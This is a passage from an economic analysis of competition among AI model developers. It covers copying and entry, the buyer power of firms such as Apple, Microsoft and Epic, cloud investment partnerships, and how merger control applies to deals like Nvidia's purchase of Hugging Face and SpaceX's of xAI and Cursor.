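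In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its Llama model only with researchers who applied for them. About a week after applications opened, a copy appeared on the forum 4chan. New models based on Llama followed within weeks, and by the end of the year 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced were descended from it. Customers still adopted the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leak was a limited test of whether leaked weights would draw customers away from closed models, because Llama was useful but well behind the frontier when it came out, and it did not match GPT-4.

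Azoulay and colleagues list six complementary assets: computers for training, systems that serve a model to customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and improvements that come from users. Some look like stronger barriers to entry than others. Anybody can run a published benchmark, whereas strict safety rules could favour firms that already have the staff to comply with them.

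Computers are the hardest of these assets to build, but a newcomer can rent them. An asset keeps rivals out only if its owners refuse to share it, and so far the owners of computers have competed to rent them to Anthropic. Its suppliers include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which all develop their own models. This weakens the prediction considerably, though it would become stronger again if the owners began to keep scarce machines for themselves or to demand control in return for access.

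### Copying, entry and specialisation

GPT-4's lead did not last. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI's best model still ranked first, but based on the scores, people would prefer its answer to that of Google's best model only 55% of the time. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the frontier was open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

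A newcomer can save money by training its model on a leading model's answers. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way, training a small version of Llama on text from an OpenAI model. If copying cut the small firm's training cost in the first example from $10 billion to $1 billion, its average cost would drop to $2.50 a batch, below the large firm's $3, even though it sells a fifth as much. If the copy were as good as the original, nobody would want to pay more for the original.

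Early evidence suggests that copies of leading models are not as good as the originals. Vipra and Korinek cite a study by Gudibande and colleagues in which such imitations resembled ChatGPT on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of leading models. Developers also can't copy a model until it has been released. Copying should therefore lower the price of older models more than that of new ones.

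Smaller developers can also compete by specialising. Different companies already lead in different uses, and for customers who buy from several of them, a second model offers something the first does not.

Serving costs matter more than the phrase "low variable cost" suggests. Azoulay and colleagues cite an informal estimate that running ChatGPT for a week might cost more than training GPT-4 did. Agents increase serving costs, since one long programming task can involve hundreds of requests, each of which may include much of the work so far. They therefore push the market towards the bottom two rows of the example table, where serving makes up most of the cost and size is less of an advantage.

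Anthropic's accounts suggest that size still gives a developer an advantage. In the last quarter of 2025, the company brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power. Two quarters later, it brought in $2.08 per dollar, on revenue of $11.6 billion. If its computing costs were proportional to use, and its prices and efficiency had not changed, the ratio would have stayed the same. Some of the improvement may have come from models becoming cheaper to run, but a change this large is what one would expect from a company spreading a large fixed cost over many more customers.

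### How the forecasts have fared

Dozens of developers now compete behind the frontier, but at the frontier, mainly people with billions of dollars have overcome the barriers to entry. In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open-source developers. The Brussels think tank Bruegel concluded the same year that barriers to entry were low or surmountable. The engineer and Bruegel were right about models behind the frontier. Most of the recent arrivals on OpenRouter offer open-weight models.

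Vipra and Korinek predicted this split, expecting a few firms to dominate the leading models while others competed for the remaining demand with less capable ones. The low prices of open-weight models fit that forecast. But the tendency towards a single supplier has been weaker than they suggested when they wrote of natural monopoly. OpenAI, for example, lost its lead among business customers despite updating GPT-4 seven times in under twenty months.

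The 2024 paper described competition so fierce that leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. That no longer fits Anthropic, whose revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice the cost of all its computing power, including any not used to serve customers. This is only weak evidence that competition has softened, because a shortage of computing capacity could keep prices up even if no developer had market power.

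The market for models seems to be growing faster than the cost of training them. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic took some of that revenue from rivals, but the whole market must still have grown several times over in a year, faster than either data-centre spending or the estimated cost of a training run. By the formula above, the market should have room for more frontier developers than in 2024, yet the top three's share of business spending has risen. Training costs alone do not explain that rise. A likelier reason is that businesses send their most valuable work, above all programming, to whichever model is best at it, so a modest lead in quality brings a large lead in revenue.

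Such a lead could grow by itself if the best model also helped its developer build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and warned that it might put one company far enough ahead to dominate the market, unless further progress became too difficult too quickly. Their evidence in 2024 was that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, "closing the loop" is now the company's core business plan, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. But all the leading developers can use their own models this way, so the loop favours one of them only if its models are better or it uses them better. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz considers that poor by the company's standards and thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because its models had become less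 competitive in practice.

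## How do a few large software buyers shape which models spread?

When people use a language model in an office program or a phone assistant, the company that made the software has usually chosen the model for them. Apple, Microsoft and Epic, the hospital-record supplier, each make that choice for a very large number of people. There is good evidence that such companies influence which models reach the public. It is much harder to show that they force model providers to accept less than a competitive price, which is what economists usually mean by oligopsony power.

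### What happens to a price when there are few buyers

Suppose farmers will grow 50 tonnes of tomatoes at $50 a tonne, 51 tonnes at $51, and so on, because each extra tonne needs worse land. The only buyer is a cannery, to which every tonne is worth $100. The cannery pays every farmer the same price, so a 51st tonne would cost it $51 plus an extra $1 on each of the other 50, or $101 in all. It therefore stops at 50 tonnes. The farmers get half of what their tomatoes are worth to the cannery, and they sell half as much as they would if many canneries competed for the crop and bid the price up to $100.

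With four equal canneries, the price settles at $80 and each buys 20 tonnes. One more tonne would cost a cannery $81, plus $1 more for each of the 20 tonnes it already buys, which is again $101. Each cannery restricts its buying less than a single buyer would because its rivals pay most of the price rise it causes. The canneries don't need to meet or agree to hold back.

The French economist Antoine Cournot worked out this kind of reasoning for sellers in 1838, and it applies equally well to buyers. Let v be the value of a unit to a buyer, w the price, q the amount one buyer takes and Q the total. An extra unit brings the buyer v − w, but it also raises the price of the buyer's other q units by w′, the slope of the supply curve. The buyer stops when the two are equal:

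v − w = w′q

If there are n equal buyers, q is Q/n. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which sellers increase the amount they offer when the price rises by 1%, and it equals w/(w′Q). Substituting both into the equation gives v − w = w/(nε), and therefore:

w = v / (1 + 1/(nε))

The table gives the price as a share of what the product is worth to the buyers.

| Equal buyers | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
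|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 83% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 83% | 91% | 98% |

Sellers who can easily take their business elsewhere have a high ε, and then even a single buyer cannot push them down very far.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The product is uniform, every unit is worth the same to every buyer, and everybody trades at one price. Buyers choose their quantities simultaneously and without colluding. The sellers are too small to bargain, and no new buyer enters when the price falls.

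A buyer that makes a share s of all purchases stops buying where v = w(1 + s/ε), where v is the model's value to the buyer, w is its price and ε is the elasticity of supply. A small buyer therefore has little effect on the price. Apple's reported payment to Google for AI models, about $1 billion a year, is roughly 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If ε were 1, a buyer with 2% of the market would pay about 98% of the model's value.

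The assumption that sellers are small fits even worse, since three companies receive nearly all of what US businesses spend on models. When there are few firms on both sides, they bargain, and the price depends on what each could do without the other. For example, a phone maker might value model A at $6 billion a year and model B at $5.5 billion, with either costing its provider $0.5 billion to supply. If both providers want the contract, B's provider will go as low as $0.5 billion, which would leave the phone maker $5 billion better off. A's provider has to match that, so it can charge at most $1 billion. Competition between the sellers therefore lets the phone maker pay only a sixth of what model A is worth to it. A low price is poor evidence of oligopsony, because if B's provider dropped out, the price could be several times higher with the same number of buyers.

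There is hardly any empirical research on oligopsony (market power held by a few large buyers) in AI. Most studies of competition in the industry are about sellers. Without an estimate of how much the supply of model access responds to price, nobody can say how far below its value a large buyer gets a model. The contracts are also secret, so what follows relies heavily on company statements and press reports.

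### Apple's bargain with Google

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Their joint statement, published by Google (2026), gave no price. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) had reported a price of about $1 billion a year, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the talks.

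Apple first planned to rebuild Siri, its voice assistant, around Anthropic's Claude. MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) quotes the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman, who said that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel" by demanding several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually. APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, which reposts a CNET story, gives the price as $1.5 billion a year. The two accounts would agree if $1.5 billion was the first year's price, because two doublings would bring the three-year average to $3.5 billion.

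Apple said in the joint statement that it chose Google because Google's technology was the most capable, but 9to5Mac relays a report that price, rather than performance, decided it. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI chose not to supply Apple, so OpenAI was apparently not bidding. This looks a lot like the example of the phone maker. Apple got a lower price because a second provider wanted the contract, and before that Anthropic seems to have been in the stronger position. Google also had other business with Apple. In 2022 it paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, so the fee for the models may not reflect their value alone.

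Apple's size may have mattered more for the other terms. At a briefing covered by MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Apple executives said that four of the company's five new models run on Apple's own chips and were refined using the outputs of Gemini frontier models. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out that Google's terms forbid ordinary customers from using its services to develop competing models. Apple, which could have afforded to train a frontier model itself, got permission to refine its models with the outputs of Google's best models and keep the result.

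The fifth and most capable model handles complex reasoning and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Apple required a configuration in which those chips could not read the contents of its servers, and it says outside researchers can verify that nobody stores or accesses users' data. Users benefit from this requirement even if they don't know about it. A hospital or a small software company could hardly have persuaded Google and Nvidia to set up a system like this.

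The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* describes the new Siri as powered by a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple calls all five models its own, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and says that none of them is a model Google offers to its customers. Either way, Google's work now shapes the answers on many of Apple's devices. The Next Web counts more than 1.5 billion Apple devices in use, so the reported fee comes to about 67 cents per device per year. If Apple replaced Google in a few years, most owners would still see Siri and might not notice the change.

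A provider can also win a place on the iPhone and get little from it. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let Siri pass requests to ChatGPT, and expected billions of dollars in subscriptions. By June 2026 OpenAI was considering legal action, complaining that users had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that Apple showed its answers in small windows. Apple had meanwhile built a menu for choosing between rival assistants but had not switched it on.

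### Microsoft's several suppliers

Microsoft relied almost entirely on OpenAI when it began adding AI to its office software under the name Copilot. OpenAI models that Microsoft runs in its own data centres are still the default in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Berry (2026), but the product now uses other models too.

On 7 January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, a firm that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. In *Connect to AI subprocessor*, Microsoft explains that it switched Anthropic's models on for most commercial customers unless their administrators objected. It left them off in the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom because the models fell outside its commitment to keep European customers' data in Europe. Microsoft did much the same in July with models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. In *OpenAI models will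 soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), it gave administrators from 9 to 24 July to refuse and warned that some features might not work if they did.

Few model providers could reach so many offices in two weeks by themselves. But even when a setting permits a model, people may not use it. In Excel, for instance, users still had to select "Try Claude", and Microsoft has not published how many did.

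The arrangement also replaced Anthropic's commercial terms with Microsoft's for customers who use Claude in Copilot. Anthropic now works under Microsoft's oversight, and Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims covers Claude's output in Copilot. A single familiar contract helps firms with few lawyers, but it also means that Anthropic reaches these customers on conditions it had to negotiate with Microsoft.

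Microsoft has had less success with the price, at least by its own account. Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, called Anthropic "extremely expensive" in June 2026 and said the aim was to reduce and ultimately eliminate what Microsoft pays the company, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. A buyer that could dictate prices would not need to complain about them. Microsoft does get OpenAI's models at a discount until 2032, but it negotiated the discount as a major investor and partner, so the discount is weak evidence of what a large customer could get by size alone.

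Microsoft is responding to Anthropic's prices by making its own models. Until late 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing frontier AI independently. Within months of the ban ending, it released seven models under the name MAI and began using them for some features in Excel and Outlook. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* reports that the MAI models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week, a small fraction of the total. The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic in July.

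How serious this threat is to Anthropic depends on how good the models are. Microsoft claimed that its first reasoning model matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding. The Decoder found that the published benchmarks put it well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, at about the level of China's DeepSeek V3.2. Anthropic had also released two stronger models since Opus 4.6. But a model well behind the frontier may be good enough for simple requests such as summarising an email, and this is the work a large software company can most easily take away from a supplier.

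The Decoder warns that Copilot customers could end up paying the same for weaker AI. It describes a possible scheme in which Microsoft's models would be the default and OpenAI's or Anthropic's would cost extra. Microsoft will pass any savings on to customers only if it faces enough competition.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, presents the policy as a public good. In a Wall Street Journal interview reported by Outlook Business, he objected to a handful of companies and models "doing all the learning for the world". Microsoft had just released Copilot Cowork, an agent that lets users choose between models, and was considering whether to offer a version of DeepSeek. Nadella has a point about concentration, but he also has an interest in the policy, because the software that chooses between models becomes more valuable if they become cheap and interchangeable.

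### One sector, three vendors

Hospital record systems are a clearer example, because a few vendors supply most of them and hospitals rarely switch. The research firm KLAS put Epic's share of American acute-care hospitals at 42% at the end of 2024, Oracle Health's at 23% and Meditech's at 15%. Epic's share of beds was about 55%, because it tends to serve large hospitals.

In April 2023 Epic and Microsoft agreed to bring OpenAI's models, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, into Epic's software. UC San Diego Health, UW Health in Wisconsin and Stanford Health Care were among the first to try it, using it to draft replies to patients' messages. A hospital that turned on the feature got an OpenAI model without comparing it with Google's or Anthropic's. In 2025 Epic used Microsoft's technology again, in a tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes.

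Such vendors could do little to push down the price of the models hospitals use. If suppliers of record software were the only buyers of models, and many small ones shared the 20% of hospitals that Epic, Oracle Health and Meditech do not serve, the HHI would be about 2,500, the same as for four equal buyers. With an elasticity of supply (ε) of 1, they would pay 80% of the models' value. But a model provider that dislikes Epic's offer can sell the same computing time to a bank, so the elasticity of supply to any one sector must be very high. With ε at 20, the price would be about 99% of the value. Epic's power comes from its control of the route into the record, which a company that wants to sell medical AI cannot get from a bank.

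Epic's power to choose models can help hospitals. It could test several models on medical tasks, insist on notice before a provider retires one, and keep a second supplier ready in case the first fails. A rural hospital with two IT staff could do none of this. But if Epic chooses badly, or just renews an old contract, the same model stays in hundreds of hospitals. A small developer with a better medical model could reach most of the country's patients by convincing very few people, but has few other buyers if they refuse.

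### Do customers stay with the model they are given?

A default matters less if customers ignore it. Wang and colleagues report that 65% of the 100 very large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey preferred to buy AI from their existing software suppliers when they could, because they trusted those suppliers and because buying and connecting the product was simpler. But about 80% were comfortable using models hosted directly by the model developers, up from around 40% in March 2024. Preferences can also change after people try something else. In the previous edition of the survey, software developers' rating of Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points on a standard satisfaction score once they had used the coding tool Cursor.

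*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) also found, from a survey of business leaders, that companies were using several providers at once, and suggests that they had learned to fear being locked into one. Three of the four authors have advised Microsoft on competition cases, including the investigations of its partnership with OpenAI, but their finding agrees with Ramp's payment records.

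Businesses that buy a second assistant limit Microsoft's power over them. But the vendor still selects the model behind the summary button an employee clicks in Outlook or the drafted reply a patient receives. Vendors probably have the most influence over small, routine tasks like these, which nobody thinks are worth a separate subscription.

### Researchers and training data

Technology companies also buy a lot of skilled labour, and there is proof that some of them limited competition for it. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees. In 2007, Apple's Steve Jobs had complained to Google's chief executive that a Google recruiter had approached an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter. About 64,000 workers later brought a class action, which those companies and Lucasfilm settled for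 $435 million, or roughly $6,800 a worker before lawyers' fees.

These were agreements between employers, and Cournot's buyers do not need agreements. The agreements suggest that the companies expected they would otherwise bid against each other and pay more.

In 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta recruited Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old AI researcher, with a package of about $250 million over four years after he turned down half as much. Cournot's formula assumes that everyone earns the same wage, so an employer that raises it for a new recruit has to raise it for all. Meta could instead bid for one person at a time, and two determined bidders are then enough to drive up a top researcher's pay, even when there are few employers.

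Highly paid researchers may still earn less than they are worth. Deitke's package comes to about $62 million a year, just over 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 rate, and one very good idea might be worth more than that to a leading developer. The offers are also no guide to the pay of ordinary engineers, or of the people who label data and grade models' answers, who are far easier to replace. Buyer power over those workers is plausible, but the cases above do not demonstrate it.

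A seller's size matters in deals for training data. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed in 2024 to license its journalism to OpenAI for a reported $250 million or more over five years. Reddit reportedly gets $60 million a year from Google. Also in 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on a book for three years. Authors could decline but had little chance of negotiating.

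The $2,500 may not be an oligopsony price, for two reasons. An author can license the same book to one developer after another, at almost no extra cost. Developers may also be able to do without a licence. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use on the facts before them. Anthropic still agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, because it had downloaded pirated copies. If a developer may lawfully buy a book for $20, scan it and train on it, an author will struggle to charge much more than $20 for permission, even if a hundred developers are bidding.

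## Do partnerships and takeovers put model developers under larger firms' control?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies that own shares in them and also sell competing models. None of those shareholders can outvote Anthropic's founders, and Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models. A developer can still depend on a supplier that does not own it, and merger law focuses mostly on ownership.

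### How a cloud partnership works

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about three partnerships. The FTC's resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), is the most detailed public account of such deals, but the published version omits many of their terms and often doesn't make clear which company did what.

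A partnership starts when a cloud company buys shares in a developer, or a right to its future profits, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. By January 2025, for example, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon over five years. FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, and the developer spends it all on computing that costs the company $2.5 billion to supply. The company has bought $4 billion of shares for $2.5 billion, unless it could have rented the same machines to somebody else. One cloud company wrote internally that its risk was limited because, if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

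Investors also got a share of the developer's revenue, in some cases including what customers paid the developer directly through its own API. Several got access to the developer's technology. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Engineers from one partner sometimes worked at the other. In November 2023, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could carry on the work alone: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

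Exclusivity took more than one form. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on the investor's cloud, or reserve a much better model for customers who bought from it directly. These terms keep the developer from undercutting the investor's cloud, but they also remove a reason for customers to buy from the developer directly.

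The developers got a lot in return, including engineering help, access to business customers, and computing discounts that were sometimes far larger than those the cloud companies advertised.

The FTC staff warned that such partnerships might leave less computing power for other developers, make it harder for the partners to switch cloud providers, and give investors sensitive information about companies they compete with. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said more strongly in the agency's announcement that the partnerships could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". The best evidence for this is a 2023 document in which a cloud company admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups needing short bursts of computing, although AI chips were scarce everywhere that year.

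Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, voted to publish the report but told readers to skip the part about possible harm or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The criticism is fair because the staff did not collect evidence from any start-up that had failed to get machines. But Ferguson also wanted the commission to prevent big technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat.

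### The terms at the end of 2026

The sums have grown enormously since the FTC collected its documents.

| Partnership | Invested by January 2025 | Developer's promised cloud spending at that time | Latest promised spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" | $250 billion |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion | at least $110 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion | at least $121 billion |

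Announced investments can include money that investors have not yet paid. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had committed, according to 陆 (2026), *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a Chinese business press report on Microsoft's accounts. OpenAI promised the $250 billion in October 2025, as part of a restructuring that left Microsoft owning about 27% of OpenAI. In April 2026 the companies ended their remaining exclusivity, so OpenAI can now sell its models through other clouds. Amazon had already agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and has since paid all of it, for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

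Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. In the year to June 2026, it received $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI, about 70% of its AI revenue by one estimate. OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year. Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly by cutting off supply to OpenAI.

Anthropic has spread its business across more suppliers. It has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion, according to its amended stock-market filing (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). It owes the money only as they make the capacity available. The three companies also help sell its models. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). Anthropic could probably survive a dispute with one of these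 companies, but is unlikely to survive one with all three.

The larger firms that have invested in Anthropic have little formal power over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its "strategic business partners" mostly hold non-voting shares. After the listing, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will generally choose most of the directors. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic but has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Google may have more influence through money than through shares, because it can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets. Such targets would give Anthropic a strong reason to put sales first, even if Google never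 asked it to.

Amazon and Microsoft each now own shares in both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which economists call common ownership. If OpenAI takes a customer from Anthropic by cutting its price, Amazon's loss on its Anthropic stake partly or wholly cancels the gain on its OpenAI stake. Amazon would therefore prefer the two to compete less on price, though small stakes and non-voting shares give it few ways to make that happen.

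### Why merger control rarely applies

A competition authority can review a deal as a merger only if the buyer gains enough influence over the other company, and usually only if the companies are large enough. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has one of the broadest tests, which covers deals that give one company "material influence" over another's policy. That may take much less than half the shares. Even so, the authority found that none of the four AI partnerships it examined qualified for a merger investigation.

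| Partnership | CMA decision | Why it did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but had not moved from influence to control |

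The OpenAI decision shows how a partnership can escape merger review when the developer becomes important only after its partner gains influence. When Microsoft gained its influence in 2019, OpenAI was a research laboratory with hardly any customers, so an authority had little reason to worry. By the time OpenAI was important, the CMA could review the partnership only if Microsoft had since moved from influence to control. After more than a year, the CMA decided that it had not, partly because OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft's computers. The decision concerned only whether the CMA could review the partnership as a merger, not whether the partnership harmed competition.

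Other authorities reached similar results. Germany's Federal Cartel Office concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had done too little business in Germany in 2019 for the deal to need approval. The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft did not have lasting control, which its test requires. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before buying voting shares worth more than about $134 million, but non-voting shares do not count, however much they cost. The agencies can still challenge a deal that did not require notification. They can also challenge an exclusive contract under the ordinary rules on restrictive agreements and monopolisation, but they must then prove harm from a contract already in force, usually years after the companies signed it.

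### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A large firm can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it, by licensing its technology and hiring its founders and leading engineers. The licence fee repays the start-up's investors, and the start-up continues with fewer people and usually a smaller business.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of the model developer Inflection, to head Microsoft AI. Amazon hired the head of Adept that June. In August Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who had co-founded Character.AI. He now helps lead work on Gemini.

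The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger because Microsoft had acquired a team and its know-how as well as a licence. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few British users and its models were not strong competitors. The merger finding matters more than the clearance because it means that, in Britain at least, a company cannot avoid review just by not buying the start-up's legal entity.

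Nvidia made a much larger deal with Groq in December 2025. Groq, which is unrelated to xAI's Grok models, designed chips for running finished models quickly, a job Nvidia's chips also do. Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder, its president and other staff. Three months earlier, investors had valued the whole company at $6.9 billion. The difference could reflect how useful Nvidia found the technology or how much it wanted to keep a rival from growing, but it is impossible to tell which from the price alone.

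Groq described the licence as non-exclusive, so it could in principle sell the same technology to AMD. But the licence would be worth much less to AMD without the engineers who know how to turn the designs into working chips. The description also affects merger review, because US rules can treat an exclusive licence as a purchase of assets, whereas a non-exclusive one normally needs no notification. The rules also require the agencies to ignore arrangements made to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the deal. The Justice Department is reportedly examining whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

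### Nvidia, Hugging Face and Run:ai

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face outright for $12.93 billion (Cirrone, 2026, *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*). Hugging Face runs the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them, along with datasets and demonstrations, and it maintains free software that many programmers use to run those models. Nvidia says more than 18 million people use the platform, according to AiSeek's *DOJ probes Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026). In 2023 Hugging Face raised money from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, so some of Nvidia's chip rivals had helped to finance it as a neutral platform.

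By late October the Justice Department was asking how the takeover would affect competition. Stan cites a Reuters report that officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use the platform against rivals. The department had already been investigating Nvidia for years over its takeovers, its stakes in other firms and the way it sells chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

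Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing any models. It could make new models run well on its own chips the day they are released and leave AMD's customers waiting a few weeks. It could also see before its competitors which models businesses were downloading and which chips they planned to use.

Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and says Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The promise is somewhat believable, because Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and developers might leave if the site favored one manufacturer. The European Commission accepted a similar argument in 2018, when it let Microsoft buy GitHub, the main site for sharing computer code, for $7.5 billion. But Nvidia could keep the site open to every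 model and still support rival chips less well than its own. Outsiders would also find it hard to enforce a voluntary promise unless an authority made it a condition of approval.

The Commission may not get to review the deal this time. A merger normally falls under EU review if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion and at least two of them each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. An alternative test lowers the second figure to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in at least three member states. Hugging Face gives most of its services away, so its turnover is probably too low for either test, despite its price.

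The European Commission can also review a takeover that is too small for the EU tests if a country uses its own powers to refer it, though Nvidia is trying to end this practice. In 2024 Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software lets many users share a group of AI chips. The deal was too small for the EU tests, but Italy referred it to the Commission using its "call-in" power, which lets it demand notification of some small deals. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024, after finding that customers would still have other software to choose from.

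Nvidia nevertheless challenged the Commission's right to take the case. It relies on a September 2024 ruling about the genetics company Illumina, in which the EU's highest court held that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. Italy had this power, but only because a recent law let it choose to review deals below its usual thresholds. Nvidia argues that companies therefore cannot know in advance which deals need approval. The EU's General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

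If the Commission wins, a country with a call-in power could ask it to examine the Hugging Face takeover in the same way. If Nvidia wins, that would be much harder, though not necessarily impossible. Germany can review a deal without a call-in power when the deal is worth more than €400 million and the target has substantial operations there, even if the target earns very little. The Federal Cartel Office would first have to decide that Hugging Face's German users amount to substantial operations.

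### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 put computing and models under one owner, although Elon Musk already ran both companies. SpaceX then bought the programming tool Cursor and by December had renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX now owns data centres, models and an application that programmers use every day. Cursor had grown by offering models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete with xAI's.

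A merger between a model developer and an application developer can lower prices. Suppose xAI spends 40 cents processing a batch of requests to Grok and charges an independent application developer $1 for it. The application developer treats the whole dollar as its cost and adds its own profit on top. A company that owned both businesses would have a cost of only 40 cents, so it could lower the price, attract more customers and make more money in total. Economists call this the elimination of double marginalisation.

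The same calculation gives SpaceX a reason to steer programmers away from its rivals. It still has to pay Anthropic the full price for Claude, so it earns more each time a programmer uses Grok instead. SpaceX could raise Grok's share by lowering its price, which would benefit programmers, but it could also do so without benefiting them, by slowing the connection to Claude or repeatedly changing the default setting back to Grok.

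SpaceX also rents computers to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month until 2029, according to The State of AI, a website on AI companies. Inter Capital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes what appears to be the same contract, worth up to $45 billion, and adds that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore withdraw the machines from Anthropic, a competitor, within three months, but it would give up about $15 billion a year unless it found another tenant or a better use for them. Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper machines, but it also risks losing these when replacements are scarce.

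### Finance or foreclosure?

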